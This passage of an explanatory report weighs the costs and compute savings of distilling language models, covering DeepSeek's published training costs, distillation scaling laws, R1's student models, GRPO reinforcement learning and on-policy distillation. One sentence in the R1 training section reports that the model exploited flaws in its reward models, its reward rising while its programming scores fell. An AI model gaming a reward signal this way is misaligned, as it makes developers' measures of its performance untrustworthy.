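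The Stanford group also had Gemini answer about 59,000 questions before choosing the 1,000 it used, and the $14 doesn't include the cost of those answers or any earlier trials. Still, s1 shows that a good base model needs very few examples to reason at length, and Epoch AI drew the same lesson from R1. An outsider can repeat s1 cheaply as long as someone else publishes a strong base model.

### What DeepSeek's published costs cover

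DeepSeek's own cost figures became famous as evidence that a nearly frontier model could be cheap to train. The company published the figure for V3 in December 2024 and the figure for R1 in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. Both assume that an H800 GPU rents for $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
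| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The last three training rows add up to the $294,000 that Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China’s Astonishing DeepSeek* gave as the cost of R1. That total excludes the training of V3, the model R1 was built on, which accounts for 95 per cent of the chip time in the table. It also excludes the trials DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model before moving to the full-size one.

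The $5.6 million for V3 has a similar limit, which DeepSeek stated in the report. It covers the official training run but not earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of building a cluster. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of research compute as those of OpenAI, MiniMax and Zhipu (10 to 23 per cent), V3 would correspond to about $25 million to $58 million of research compute in all. This is only a rough guide, since DeepSeek has not published accounts as MiniMax and Zhipu had to.

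Two checks support DeepSeek's figure for the final run, which some commentators suspected was understated. Epoch AI calculated that performing 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 55 days on 2,048 chips means running them at about 23 per cent of their peak speed, which is unremarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, against the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Both checks cover only the run DeepSeek described, not what it spent on finding the design.

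V3 was still extremely good for the compute it used, according to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. Epoch AI notes that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice the compute and scored much lower. It attributes V3's advantage to better algorithms, and perhaps better data.

Epoch AI estimated R1's cost at about $1 million, more than three times the figure DeepSeek later published. Based on DeepSeek's earlier work, it had assumed that the model made 65,536 attempts in each step of reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek later disclosed that R1-Zero made 512. The rollouts were long and probably used the chips inefficiently, which would explain why Epoch AI overestimated the cost by a much smaller factor than the number of attempts.

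### What the distiller still has to pay for

At DeepSeek's prices, a follower that trained its own copy of V3 and then fine-tuned it on 100 billion tokens bought from a teacher model would spend $5.6 million on the final training run and $36,000 on fine-tuning. The tokens would cost up to $2.5 million more. Adding reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero would bring the total to up to about $8.3 million, 30 per cent of it for the tokens.

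V3 cost much less than the roughly $22 million needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the low end of the estimate for GPT-4o, but nearly all the saving comes from V3's smaller and more efficient pretraining run. Buying answers from another model adds to the cost, so distillation saves money only if those answers let the follower pretrain a smaller model, skip experiments or do less reinforcement learning than it otherwise would.

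A follower can avoid pretraining by starting from someone else's open-weight model, as the Berkeley and Stanford groups did, but it is limited to the sizes and designs others release. For a developer that wants its own base model, V3's price is on the low side. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that Apertus, a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million Nvidia H200 chip-hours to train on roughly the same amount of text as V3.

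Reinforcement learning was a modest expense for R1-Zero and M1. MiniMax's reinforcement learning run for M1 took three weeks and 258,000 H800 hours, which cost about $530,000. MiniMax could not have bought those rollouts from another developer. Matching newer reasoning models would probably cost more, since R1-Zero and M1 were early attempts.

Experiments are the largest item that bought answers might reduce, although a distiller adds some of its own when it tests teachers and data.

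Serving costs rise with the number of users, wherever the training data came from. DeepSeek's R1 launched at $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to OpenAI's higher margins. The lower price benefited DeepSeek's customers, but a company that sells close to cost earns little to fund its next training run.

### Buying answers as a way to rent compute

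Lambert's point that an API gives a developer more compute matters most to a company that has the money for more chips than export controls or shortages let it buy. He thinks getting access to a "banned" API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and setting them up.

A developer that buys output from a leading model is paying for quality, so it makes little sense to do so when an open-weight model would do the job. For $2.5 million, a developer could rent 1.25 million H800 hours at $2 an hour, which is nearly half of what V3's final training run took and enough to run about 580 chips for three months. The same money would buy more than a trillion output tokens from R1 at its launch price, against 100 billion from Opus 4.6. DeepSeek spent about $2.30 in chip time on each million tokens of fine-tuning data it kept, about a tenth of Anthropic's output price.

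The buyer also can't pretrain a model or run its own reinforcement learning on the seller's chips, though it can get answers, cleaned data and grades from them.

For a developer with a strong base model and good researchers, buying answers from another model may save surprisingly little money. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on the whole R1 project, including the models that wrote the data. An outsider buying the same 4.3 billion tokens at o1's price in January 2025 would have paid about $260,000, and o1 did not show its reasoning traces. At Opus 4.6's price a year later, the same tokens would have cost $108,000. The comparison favors DeepSeek because it leaves out the failed attempts and the time it took to learn the method. A follower that buys answers can start training as soon as they arrive, without first building a model that can write them.

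Collecting answers becomes expensive at very large scale. If Lambert's figures for exchange length apply to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, those exchanges would cost between about $15 million and $94 million at Opus 4.6 list prices, depending on the mix of input and output. Even the lower figure is more than twice the cost DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run.

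Wildeford and Bearman, who want the United States to sanction the companies involved, argue that the cost of distillation is trivial relative to the value extracted. They cite the $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent on research compute since 2024. The top of Lambert's range, $10 million, is less than 0.1% of that. But the $18 billion paid for every model and experiment at both companies, including the failures, and nobody can get all of that from 100 billion or 400 billion tokens. Wildeford and Bearman accept that there is dispute over how much capability a model gains through distillation.

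The expense is larger relative to the buyer's own budget. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year. Its alleged 13 million exchanges would have cost between $3.3 million and $8.1 million if every token were an output token, or 2 to 6 per cent of that spending.

### The alternative of paying people

Leading American developers also pay for teaching material. They buy much of it from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in fields like math, medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. A model trained on that work imitates the experts much as a distilled model imitates its teacher. The contracts and the ethics differ, but distillers and buyers of expert data both want good examples that they can't easily produce themselves.

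A teacher model produces training examples for far less than human experts would. At Opus 4.6's output price, a math solution of average length for R1's fine-tuning set costs about 15 cents. An expert who earned $50 an hour and took two hours to write a comparable solution would cost $100. For all 395,000 math examples, the model would cost about $60,000 and the experts nearly $40 million. The expert's wage and hours are only illustrative, and a person would probably write a much shorter solution, but even at $10 per solution, experts would cost more than 60 times as much as the model.

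Developers consider quality as well as price when choosing between human and synthetic data. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any human-written reasoning partly because it suspected that human patterns might limit what the model could discover. But it paid people to check the synthetic reasoning it added to some of its non-reasoning examples, and Lambert thinks some data still needs exclusively human input.

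A follower that buys answers from a leading model also gets some benefit from the experts the model's owner has already paid, which comparisons of FLOP don't count. A Chinese developer that lost access to American models could hire experts in China, which has plenty of mathematicians and programmers. It would pay more and wait longer for each example, but it would not need more chips.

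## How much compute distillation replaces

Distillation replaces compute only if a student trained on a teacher's answers can match a model that took more compute to train. Estimates since 2023 range from almost no benefit to compute savings of a hundredfold or more, mostly because researchers used different tests and compared the student with different baselines.

### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. One group claimed that its model, Vicuna, had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online.

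About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on benchmarks with definite answers, the imitators did no better than before, and sometimes worse. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

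| Model size | Before fine-tuning | After broad imitation | After narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the model before imitation training also used a list 13 per cent of the time, and the best-trained imitation model did so 81 per cent of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompt again, it used a list 83 per cent of the time. Crowd workers who didn't know the subject could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

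Narrow imitation worked much better. For the last column, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the benchmark and trained only on those. This closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B model and ChatGPT. They argued that matching ChatGPT broadly would require either far more imitation data or a better base model, because fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it acquired in pretraining. Their broad dataset was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining dataset.

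That conclusion has held up fairly well for factual knowledge but was too pessimistic about reasoning, partly because the experiments used simple data collection and base models that were weak by later standards.

### Students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's student models started from stronger base models than the imitation models of 2023, and their training data was nearly 30 times larger than the biggest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. Most of their examples also contained long worked solutions. A worked solution can teach a method that applies to many other problems, whereas the answer to a factual question teaches little beyond that fact.

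Epoch AI compares R1 with four students that DeepSeek built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME is an American high-school math contest, MATH is a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has four-option graduate-level science questions, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
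| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

In a footnote, Epoch AI describes this as distillation in the strict sense, with access to the teacher's full token probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* instead describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 generated examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the notes DeepSeek published with the models also describe fine-tuning. The difference matters for followers because only training on generated text works through a normal API.

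Independent testers got similar results on MATH and GPQA. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), the 32B student scored 91.4 on MATH and 59.6 on GPQA. AIME results are much noisier because the contest has only 30 questions a year. In the same paper's AIME tests, the 7B student scored 36.7, below the 1.5B student's 40.0. DeepSeek had reported 55.5 for the 7B student and 28.9 for the 1.5B student.

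### Why the saving differs between MATH and GPQA

Epoch AI estimates how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same scores without distillation. It finds the students needed several times less compute than that on GPQA and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a method raises a score by some number of points, the compute it saves depends on how many points more compute would have bought:

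saving ≈ 10^(points gained ÷ points per tenfold increase in compute)

The table gives rough slopes for both benchmarks. The 32B student is 21 times the size of the 1.5B student, and took 21 times the pretraining compute if Alibaba trained both on the same amount of text. It scored 10.4 points higher on MATH and 28.3 higher on GPQA, or about 8 and 21 points per tenfold increase. On those slopes, a method that added ten points would match the gain from about 19 times more compute on MATH but only three times more on GPQA. MATH scores were also close to the maximum of 100, where the slope flattens further and any measured saving becomes much larger.

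The starting models and training data were also skewed toward math. DeepSeek built the 7B and 1.5B students from Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba had already specialised for math (*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1's fine-tuning set contained only 10,124 science examples, about one for every 39 math examples.

More science examples might not have helped much, because GPQA depends heavily on knowledge the model already has. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* also tested Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on only the 1,000 examples used to train s1. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 on GPQA, about the same as DeepSeek's student, which was trained on 800,000 examples. On AIME it scored 36.7, while DeepSeek's student scored 83.3. The extra examples seem to have helped a great deal with contest problems and almost not at all with science.

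The estimated compute saving depends as much on the baseline model as on the benchmark. DeepSeek's V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 90.2 on MATH and 59.1 on GPQA. The 7B student beat it on MATH and the 14B student equalled it on GPQA. If Alibaba trained both on its full 18 trillion tokens, the 6-FLOP rule implies that they took 4.4 and 2.2 times less pretraining compute than V3. Epoch AI's figure for MATH is far higher, and V3 is a demanding baseline because it performed unusually well for its compute.

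The 32B student had about as much pretraining compute as R1, on the same assumption, and scored lower on all three tests. It did avoid the reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that when DeepSeek trained the same 32B base model with RL alone, it scored 47.0 on AIME and 91.6 on MATH. The distilled version scored 72.6 and 94.3, so for a model of this size, distillation worked better than DeepSeek's attempt with RL alone.

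The models distilled from R1 are good evidence that a follower can add reasoning to a base model it already has with little compute, but much weaker evidence that a smaller base model would be enough.

### A scaling law for distillation

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied the base model directly. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted a formula to the results of nearly 700 distillation runs. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pretraining.

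They measured each model by its loss on new text, where lower is better. For ordinary training, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become, and the other constants come from the fit. Adding parameters or tokens reduces the second term, with diminishing returns.

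For a student whose teacher has loss T, the formula becomes

student loss = T + T^(−c₀) × G × (A′ ÷ N^α′ + B′ ÷ D^β′)^γ′

G = (1 + (T ÷ (d × L(N, D)))^(1 ÷ f))^(−c × f)

The student's loss is the teacher's loss, T, plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The penalty is scaled by G, a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on how T compares with L(N, D), the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. When T is far lower than L(N, D), G is close to 1 and nearly the full penalty applies. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through T.

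The example in the table uses the published constants, a student with 1 billion parameters, and a teacher with a loss of 2.0, which is about what the ordinary formula gives for a 7.75-billion-parameter teacher in the study. The fourth column shows how much text ordinary training would need to match the distilled student.

| Student's training tokens | Loss after ordinary training | Loss after distillation | Tokens ordinary training would need | Saving |
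|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 | 58 billion | 2.9 times |
| 250 billion | 2.19 | 2.17 | 400 billion | 1.6 times |
| 4 trillion | 2.11 | 2.12 | 3.5 trillion | none |

Distillation gives the student a head start that ordinary training eventually makes up, because a model of a given size has a best achievable loss and a teacher can only help it get there sooner. The last row goes well beyond the amounts of text in the experiments, but it is consistent with Busbridge and colleagues' finding that ordinary training always catches up given enough tokens. It takes more tokens to catch up when the student is larger, which helps a developer that wants a big model.

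The table also leaves out the compute used to run the teacher. By the rule of thumb for training, the 1B student needs 6 billion operations per token, while a single forward pass through the 7.75B teacher needs 15.5 billion. Together they take 3.6 times as much compute per token as ordinary training, which more than cancels the saving in the first row. A smaller teacher would need less compute, and a developer can reuse one teacher's outputs for many students. A follower that buys its teacher's text uses none of its own chips to run the teacher.

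Busbridge and colleagues estimate that a 500-million-parameter student needs about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training to reach a loss of 2.4, and that a 10-billion-parameter student needs about half to reach 2.2. They say these figures apply when the developer must also train the teacher, but elsewhere in the paper they find that ordinary training always takes less compute in that case. The figures therefore probably apply to a developer that already has a teacher. Either way, the compute saving is at most about twofold, much less than the R1 comparisons seem to imply.

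The finding about teacher training supports the view that distillation passes the asymmetry test, because a developer that builds a teacher just to make one student wastes compute. But the leader gets part of the follower's advantage when it distils a model it has already built to serve customers.

### Why a much stronger teacher can stop helping

In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a better teacher lowers the student's loss through the first term, T, but raises the penalty in the second, which eventually outweighs the gain. For the 1B student with 20 billion tokens, reducing the teacher's loss from 2.0 to 1.7 lowers the student's loss slightly, from 2.28 to 2.25. Reducing the teacher's loss further, to 1.4, would raise the student's to 2.35, almost as high as with no teacher. The results for those stronger teachers are extrapolations, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw students get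 worse in experiments as their teachers improved.

This is called the capacity gap. A better teacher's probabilities reflect more distinctions that a small student has no room to represent, so the student's predictions drift further from them. In a simpler experiment with small networks, giving a teacher of fixed size more training data also made its students worse past a certain point. The gap therefore depends on how much more the teacher has learned than the student, and the teacher's size is only one reason it learns more. More training text lets the student make use of a stronger teacher.

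The law may not apply to the kind of distillation that companies accuse one another of. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to hold for students that learn from sampled text, but they didn't test this. Their training text was also poorly suited to reasoning, and most of their models scored close to chance on a standard math benchmark. The law describes how distillation speeds up pretraining, whereas R1's students learned a skill that web text rarely demonstrates step by step. That could explain why the estimated savings differ so much between the two lines of evidence.

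### Olmo 3 and OpenAI's small models

Epoch AI looked for cases in which a model kept its abilities across many benchmarks, and found two that give some indication of how much compute distillation replaces. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means about one-sixth of the pretraining compute.

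Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, because better data selection or other training methods could account for much of it. The token count also omits the millions of chip-hours used to make the synthetic data, so total computation may have fallen by much less than a factor of six.

Epoch AI's other case is OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones. Based on how fast they run, Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters. Human voters comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but votes of this kind also made the imitators of 2023 look as good as ChatGPT. The mini models do noticeably worse on some other benchmarks, especially those that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

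Fewer parameters also don't translate directly into less training compute, because a developer can train a small model on as much text as a large one, or more. Much of the benefit of a small model is that it is cheaper to serve. An outside distiller would probably do somewhat worse than OpenAI, which has full access to the teacher.

### Skill on new problems

Distilled models might do well on public benchmarks only because their training data resembles the tests. Epoch AI suspects that they are more likely than other models to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese developers approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look a bit closer to the frontier than they are. He thinks they need the scores to win attention in the market.

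Contests held after a model's release offer a partial check, since their questions can't have been in its training data. DeepSeek released its students in January 2025, and *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the 7B student's scores on later contests. It also gives scores on the same contests for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which another team made by training that student further with reinforcement learning on math.

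| Contest | DeepSeek's 7B student | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9 | 48.5 |
| AIME 2026 | 43.1 | 31.1 |
| Harvard–MIT tournament, February 2025 | 21.7 | 37.7 |
| Harvard–MIT tournament, February 2026 | 26.9 | 31.3 |

The student scored only three points lower on AIME 2026 than on AIME 2024, and its base model had scored below 2 on both, so the student had evidently learned to solve contest problems rather than memorised the answers. Skywork's model scored 17 points higher than the student on AIME 2024 and 12 points lower on AIME 2026, although it stayed ahead on the other contests in the table. Its lead on AIME 2024 probably came partly from familiarity with the questions. The student also scored an average of about 26 points higher than its base model on three programming benchmarks.

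These results rule out simple memorisation, but they don't show broad ability. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set consisted mostly of contest math and short programming problems. To compete with a frontier model, a company needs a model that can also work through an unfamiliar codebase, recall obscure facts and follow long instructions. A private set of such tasks, which no developer could have trained on, would be a much better test of how far distillation narrows the gap.

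Lambert describes the benefits of distillation as "very jagged". A developer with no training pipeline for a skill can get a massive improvement quickly by distilling from the best model in that area, but it gains less where it is already competent. This fits the pattern since 2023, in which narrow imitation has worked better than broad imitation and contest math has transferred better than scientific knowledge.

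### The several-fold estimate

Epoch AI concludes that distillation could let a compute-poor developer get very close to a frontier model's broad capabilities with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, except for a developer that cares only about a few narrow skills. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than the original could keep about 95 per cent of the original's benchmark performance across many domains, which is the standard it has in mind for broad capability.

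Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy and offers the figure as a weak guess. The evidence also mixes different quantities. R1's students supposedly needed less pretraining compute, Olmo 3 needed fewer tokens, and OpenAI's mini models needed fewer parameters, and nobody has established how to convert between these savings. Most of the numbers also reflect improvements other than distillation, such as reinforcement learning in R1's case and better data in Olmo 3's.

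Even a reliable estimate of a several-fold saving could not be applied directly to the tenfold gap, because the gap covers a company's whole compute budget and the savings were measured in training a single model. Dividing the gap by Olmo 3's sixfold saving would shrink it to 1.7-fold, but that assumes that distillation accounted for the whole saving, that the leader got no benefit from distillation, and that the saving applies to the entire budget. Final runs are a small part of the budget, so a threefold saving on them alone would free only 15 per cent of MiniMax's research compute and 8 per cent of Zhipu's. The companies could instead use the same compute to train a better model, but they would still have far fewer chips for experiments than Anthropic or OpenAI. Distillation may also make some experiments unnecessary, but none of these studies measured how many.

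Lambert is more sceptical than Epoch AI. He accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' post-training results, or that anyone could easily measure its effect in months gained on the frontier. Neither he nor those who think distillation extracts great value cheaply, such as Wildeford and Bearman, have published a comparison of two otherwise identical models, one trained with a rival's outputs and one without. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, complained in May 2026 that people rarely justify their views on this question with numbers. The developers accused of distilling are best placed to supply those numbers but have little reason to publish them.

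## Why reinforcement learning and agentic tasks are harder to copy

DeepSeek's student models learned contest math from 800,000 examples, but most of those examples came from a model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (RL). Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation is harder now that the best models need large-scale RL, which is why he had expected the controversy over it to fade. A follower can buy good answers from another model, but in RL a model learns from its own attempts, which the follower has to generate on its own chips.

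### The training loop

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every round of training. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and DeepSeek doubled that limit late in training. A program scored the attempts by comparing final math answers with the known ones and running the model's code against tests. The score also depended on whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer in the required places. The training software then used the scores to update the model.

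DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (attempt's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. If all 16 attempts fail, their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

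Training R1-Zero took 101,000 H800 hours, covering 10,400 updates and about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt therefore used an average of 68 seconds on one chip, which costs about 4 cents at $2 an hour, including the time spent checking attempts and updating the model.

Lambert says that generating the attempts takes most of the compute in RL, but he gives no measurement. Generating a token takes less arithmetic than training on it (about 2 FLOP per active parameter versus about 6), but chips run much further below their peak speed during generation because the model has to write tokens one after another. During an update, a chip can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. Long attempts make generation even less efficient, since a whole batch can wait for the slowest one. DeepSeek had R1-Zero draft several tokens at a time partly to shorten that wait.

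### Why another model's attempts cannot stand in

The rule behind this kind of training, in simplified form, is

update ∝ average over the model's own attempts of [advantage × gradient of ln p(attempt)]

where p(attempt) is the probability the model gives to the whole attempt, and the gradient is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise it. The average is only correct if the attempts come from the model in training. Researchers call such attempts on-policy. For an attempt by another model, the developer would have to multiply each term by p(attempt) ÷ q(attempt), where q is the other model's probability of producing it. If the student's probability is on average 1 per cent lower at each token, the ratio over 5,000 tokens is 0.99^5,000, or about 10^−22, and the attempt counts for nothing. An outsider could not even calculate the ratio, because an API does not normally reveal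 q.

A developer can leave out the correction and train on the other model's successes anyway, but this is imitation, so the student learns what a good attempt looks like without learning which of its own habits cause it to fail. Penalising the other model's failures helps even less, because the student might never have made those mistakes.

RL can use attempts by a slightly older version of the same model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them across 16 updates. GRPO corrects for the small changes in the model since the attempts were generated by using the ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old one's, capped to keep training stable.

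### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

R1-Zero was trained from the pretrained V3 base model without example answers. Its only instructions were to write out its reasoning before its answer. During training, its score on the AIME math contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark from about 55 to 90 per cent. By the end, it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often, although nobody had shown it how to reconsider a step.

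The starting figure of 15.6 per cent also matters. DeepSeek says V3's pretraining text contained a great deal of math and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek started again from V3 and trained R1 in four stages. The table shows some of the scores after each stage. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs from GitHub so that the project's own tests pass, IFEval tests whether it follows instructions about format, and ArenaHard compares its answers to chat questions with another model's.

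| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL stage | After second fine-tuning | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The "cold start" was a round of supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. DeepSeek took correct, readable attempts by R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a more conversational style, had V3 rewrite more in the same style, and had people check the results. Training on these examples made the model much better at following instructions but worse at math, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. The examples mainly improved how the model presented its reasoning. The lost ability returned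 in the first RL stage, which again scored answers by rule and added a reward for staying in one language.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples, most of them written by the model from the first RL stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this fine-tuning as continuing from the RL-trained model, but DeepSeek's list of training settings gives the V3 base model as the starting point. If the list is right, a model with no RL training reached 78.1 on AIME by imitating an RL-trained one. That would be a strong result for distillation, though the student and teacher had the same design and pretraining, which no outside distiller can arrange.

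The second RL stage took 1,700 updates. In the last 400, DeepSeek added general questions without checkable answers, scored by reward models, which are trained to predict which answer people would prefer. DeepSeek reports that this stage mainly improved chat and instruction following, with only marginal gains in math and code. It kept the training with reward models short because the model being trained began to exploit their flaws, and its reward rose while its performance on programming contests fell.

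R1's own training took 41,000 chip-hours, less than half of what R1-Zero needed, and R1 scored slightly higher on AIME. This was possible partly because R1-Zero and the model from the first RL stage had already found the good solutions.

### What demonstrations save

Good examples can let a student model skip most of the search for its first successes. A model that succeeds at a task with probability s needs on average 1 ÷ s attempts per success. The table uses R1-Zero's cost of 4 cents per attempt and its groups of 16 attempts.

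| Success rate | Attempts per success | Cost per success | Chance that 16 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | $400 | 0.2 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | $4 | 15 per cent |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | $0.40 | 81 per cent |
| 15.6 per cent | 6.4 | $0.26 | 93 per cent |

At one success in 10,000, the model would learn nothing from more than 99 per cent of the groups. If imitation raises the rate to one in ten, each success takes a thousandth as many attempts. The last row is V3's starting score on AIME. It shows why R1-Zero could learn without examples to imitate: its base model could already solve some contest math problems.

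Agentic tasks are often further beyond a model's reach before training. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that RL helped Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model little until it had learned from a stronger model's examples. On a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 5.3 per cent of the tasks before training and 1.0 per cent after RL alone, while its average over three benchmarks barely changed. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's examples raised its SWE-bench score to 23.7 per cent, and RL from there raised it to 35.7 per cent.

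Demonstrations give a follower a real advantage. They pass the asymmetry test because a leader has no stronger model to imitate and has to do the search itself. But the example of one success in 10,000 is an extreme case. A leader rarely has to search that much, because it can start with easier tasks, or collect a model's few successes, fine-tune on them and try again. Demonstrations also only get the student started. Going from one success in ten to nine in ten still takes many attempts of its own, and the leader has the compute to run more of them.

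### Why long tasks weaken imitation

An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of completing a 100-step task without a mistake. Over 1,000 steps, the chance falls to 0.004 per cent. To succeed half the time, the agent would need to be 99.3 per cent reliable at each step for the shorter task and 99.93 per cent for the longer one.

This calculation treats every mistake as fatal, which is too pessimistic for many tasks. A programming agent that breaks something usually gets an error message and can fix it. But imitation gives the student little practice at recovering, because a strong teacher seldom makes the student's mistakes and so its examples seldom show how to fix them. After one bad step, the student may be in a situation unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

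Researchers in robotics and control studied this problem well before language models. Suppose a student errs with probability ε at each step while it is on the teacher's path, and in the worst case never returns to the path after an error. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps can then grow with ε × T², because an early mistake spoils every later step. A student that always recovers makes only about ε × T mistakes. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, the student that never recovers gets 37 steps wrong on average, and the one that always recovers gets one wrong. Over 200 steps, the figures are 114 and two.

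Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The student first learns from the expert's demonstrations and then performs the task itself, with the expert sometimes taking over in the early rounds. The expert states what it would have done in each situation the student reached. The student then trains on these corrections together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. Under certain conditions, this brings the growth in mistakes back to roughly ε × T. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in tests on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

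DAgger needs an expert that stays available to respond to the student's mistakes, which a fixed file of bought answers can't do. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* points out that the distilled reasoning models of 2025, including DeepSeek's student models, s1 and OpenThinker, all learned from fixed sets of their teachers' traces.

### On-policy distillation

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a similar remedy for language models, building on earlier work by several groups. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher calculates the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. Each token then gets its own reward:

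reward = ln p(teacher) − ln p(student)

In the example of Australia's capital, Student B gave "seven" a probability of 0.35 and the teacher gave it 0.02. If the student writes "seven", the reward is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.35) = −2.9. If it writes "Canberra", which it gave 0.60 and the teacher 0.90, the reward is +0.4. Averaged over everything the student might write, this reward is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with student and teacher swapped, so maximising it moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on the text the student actually writes.

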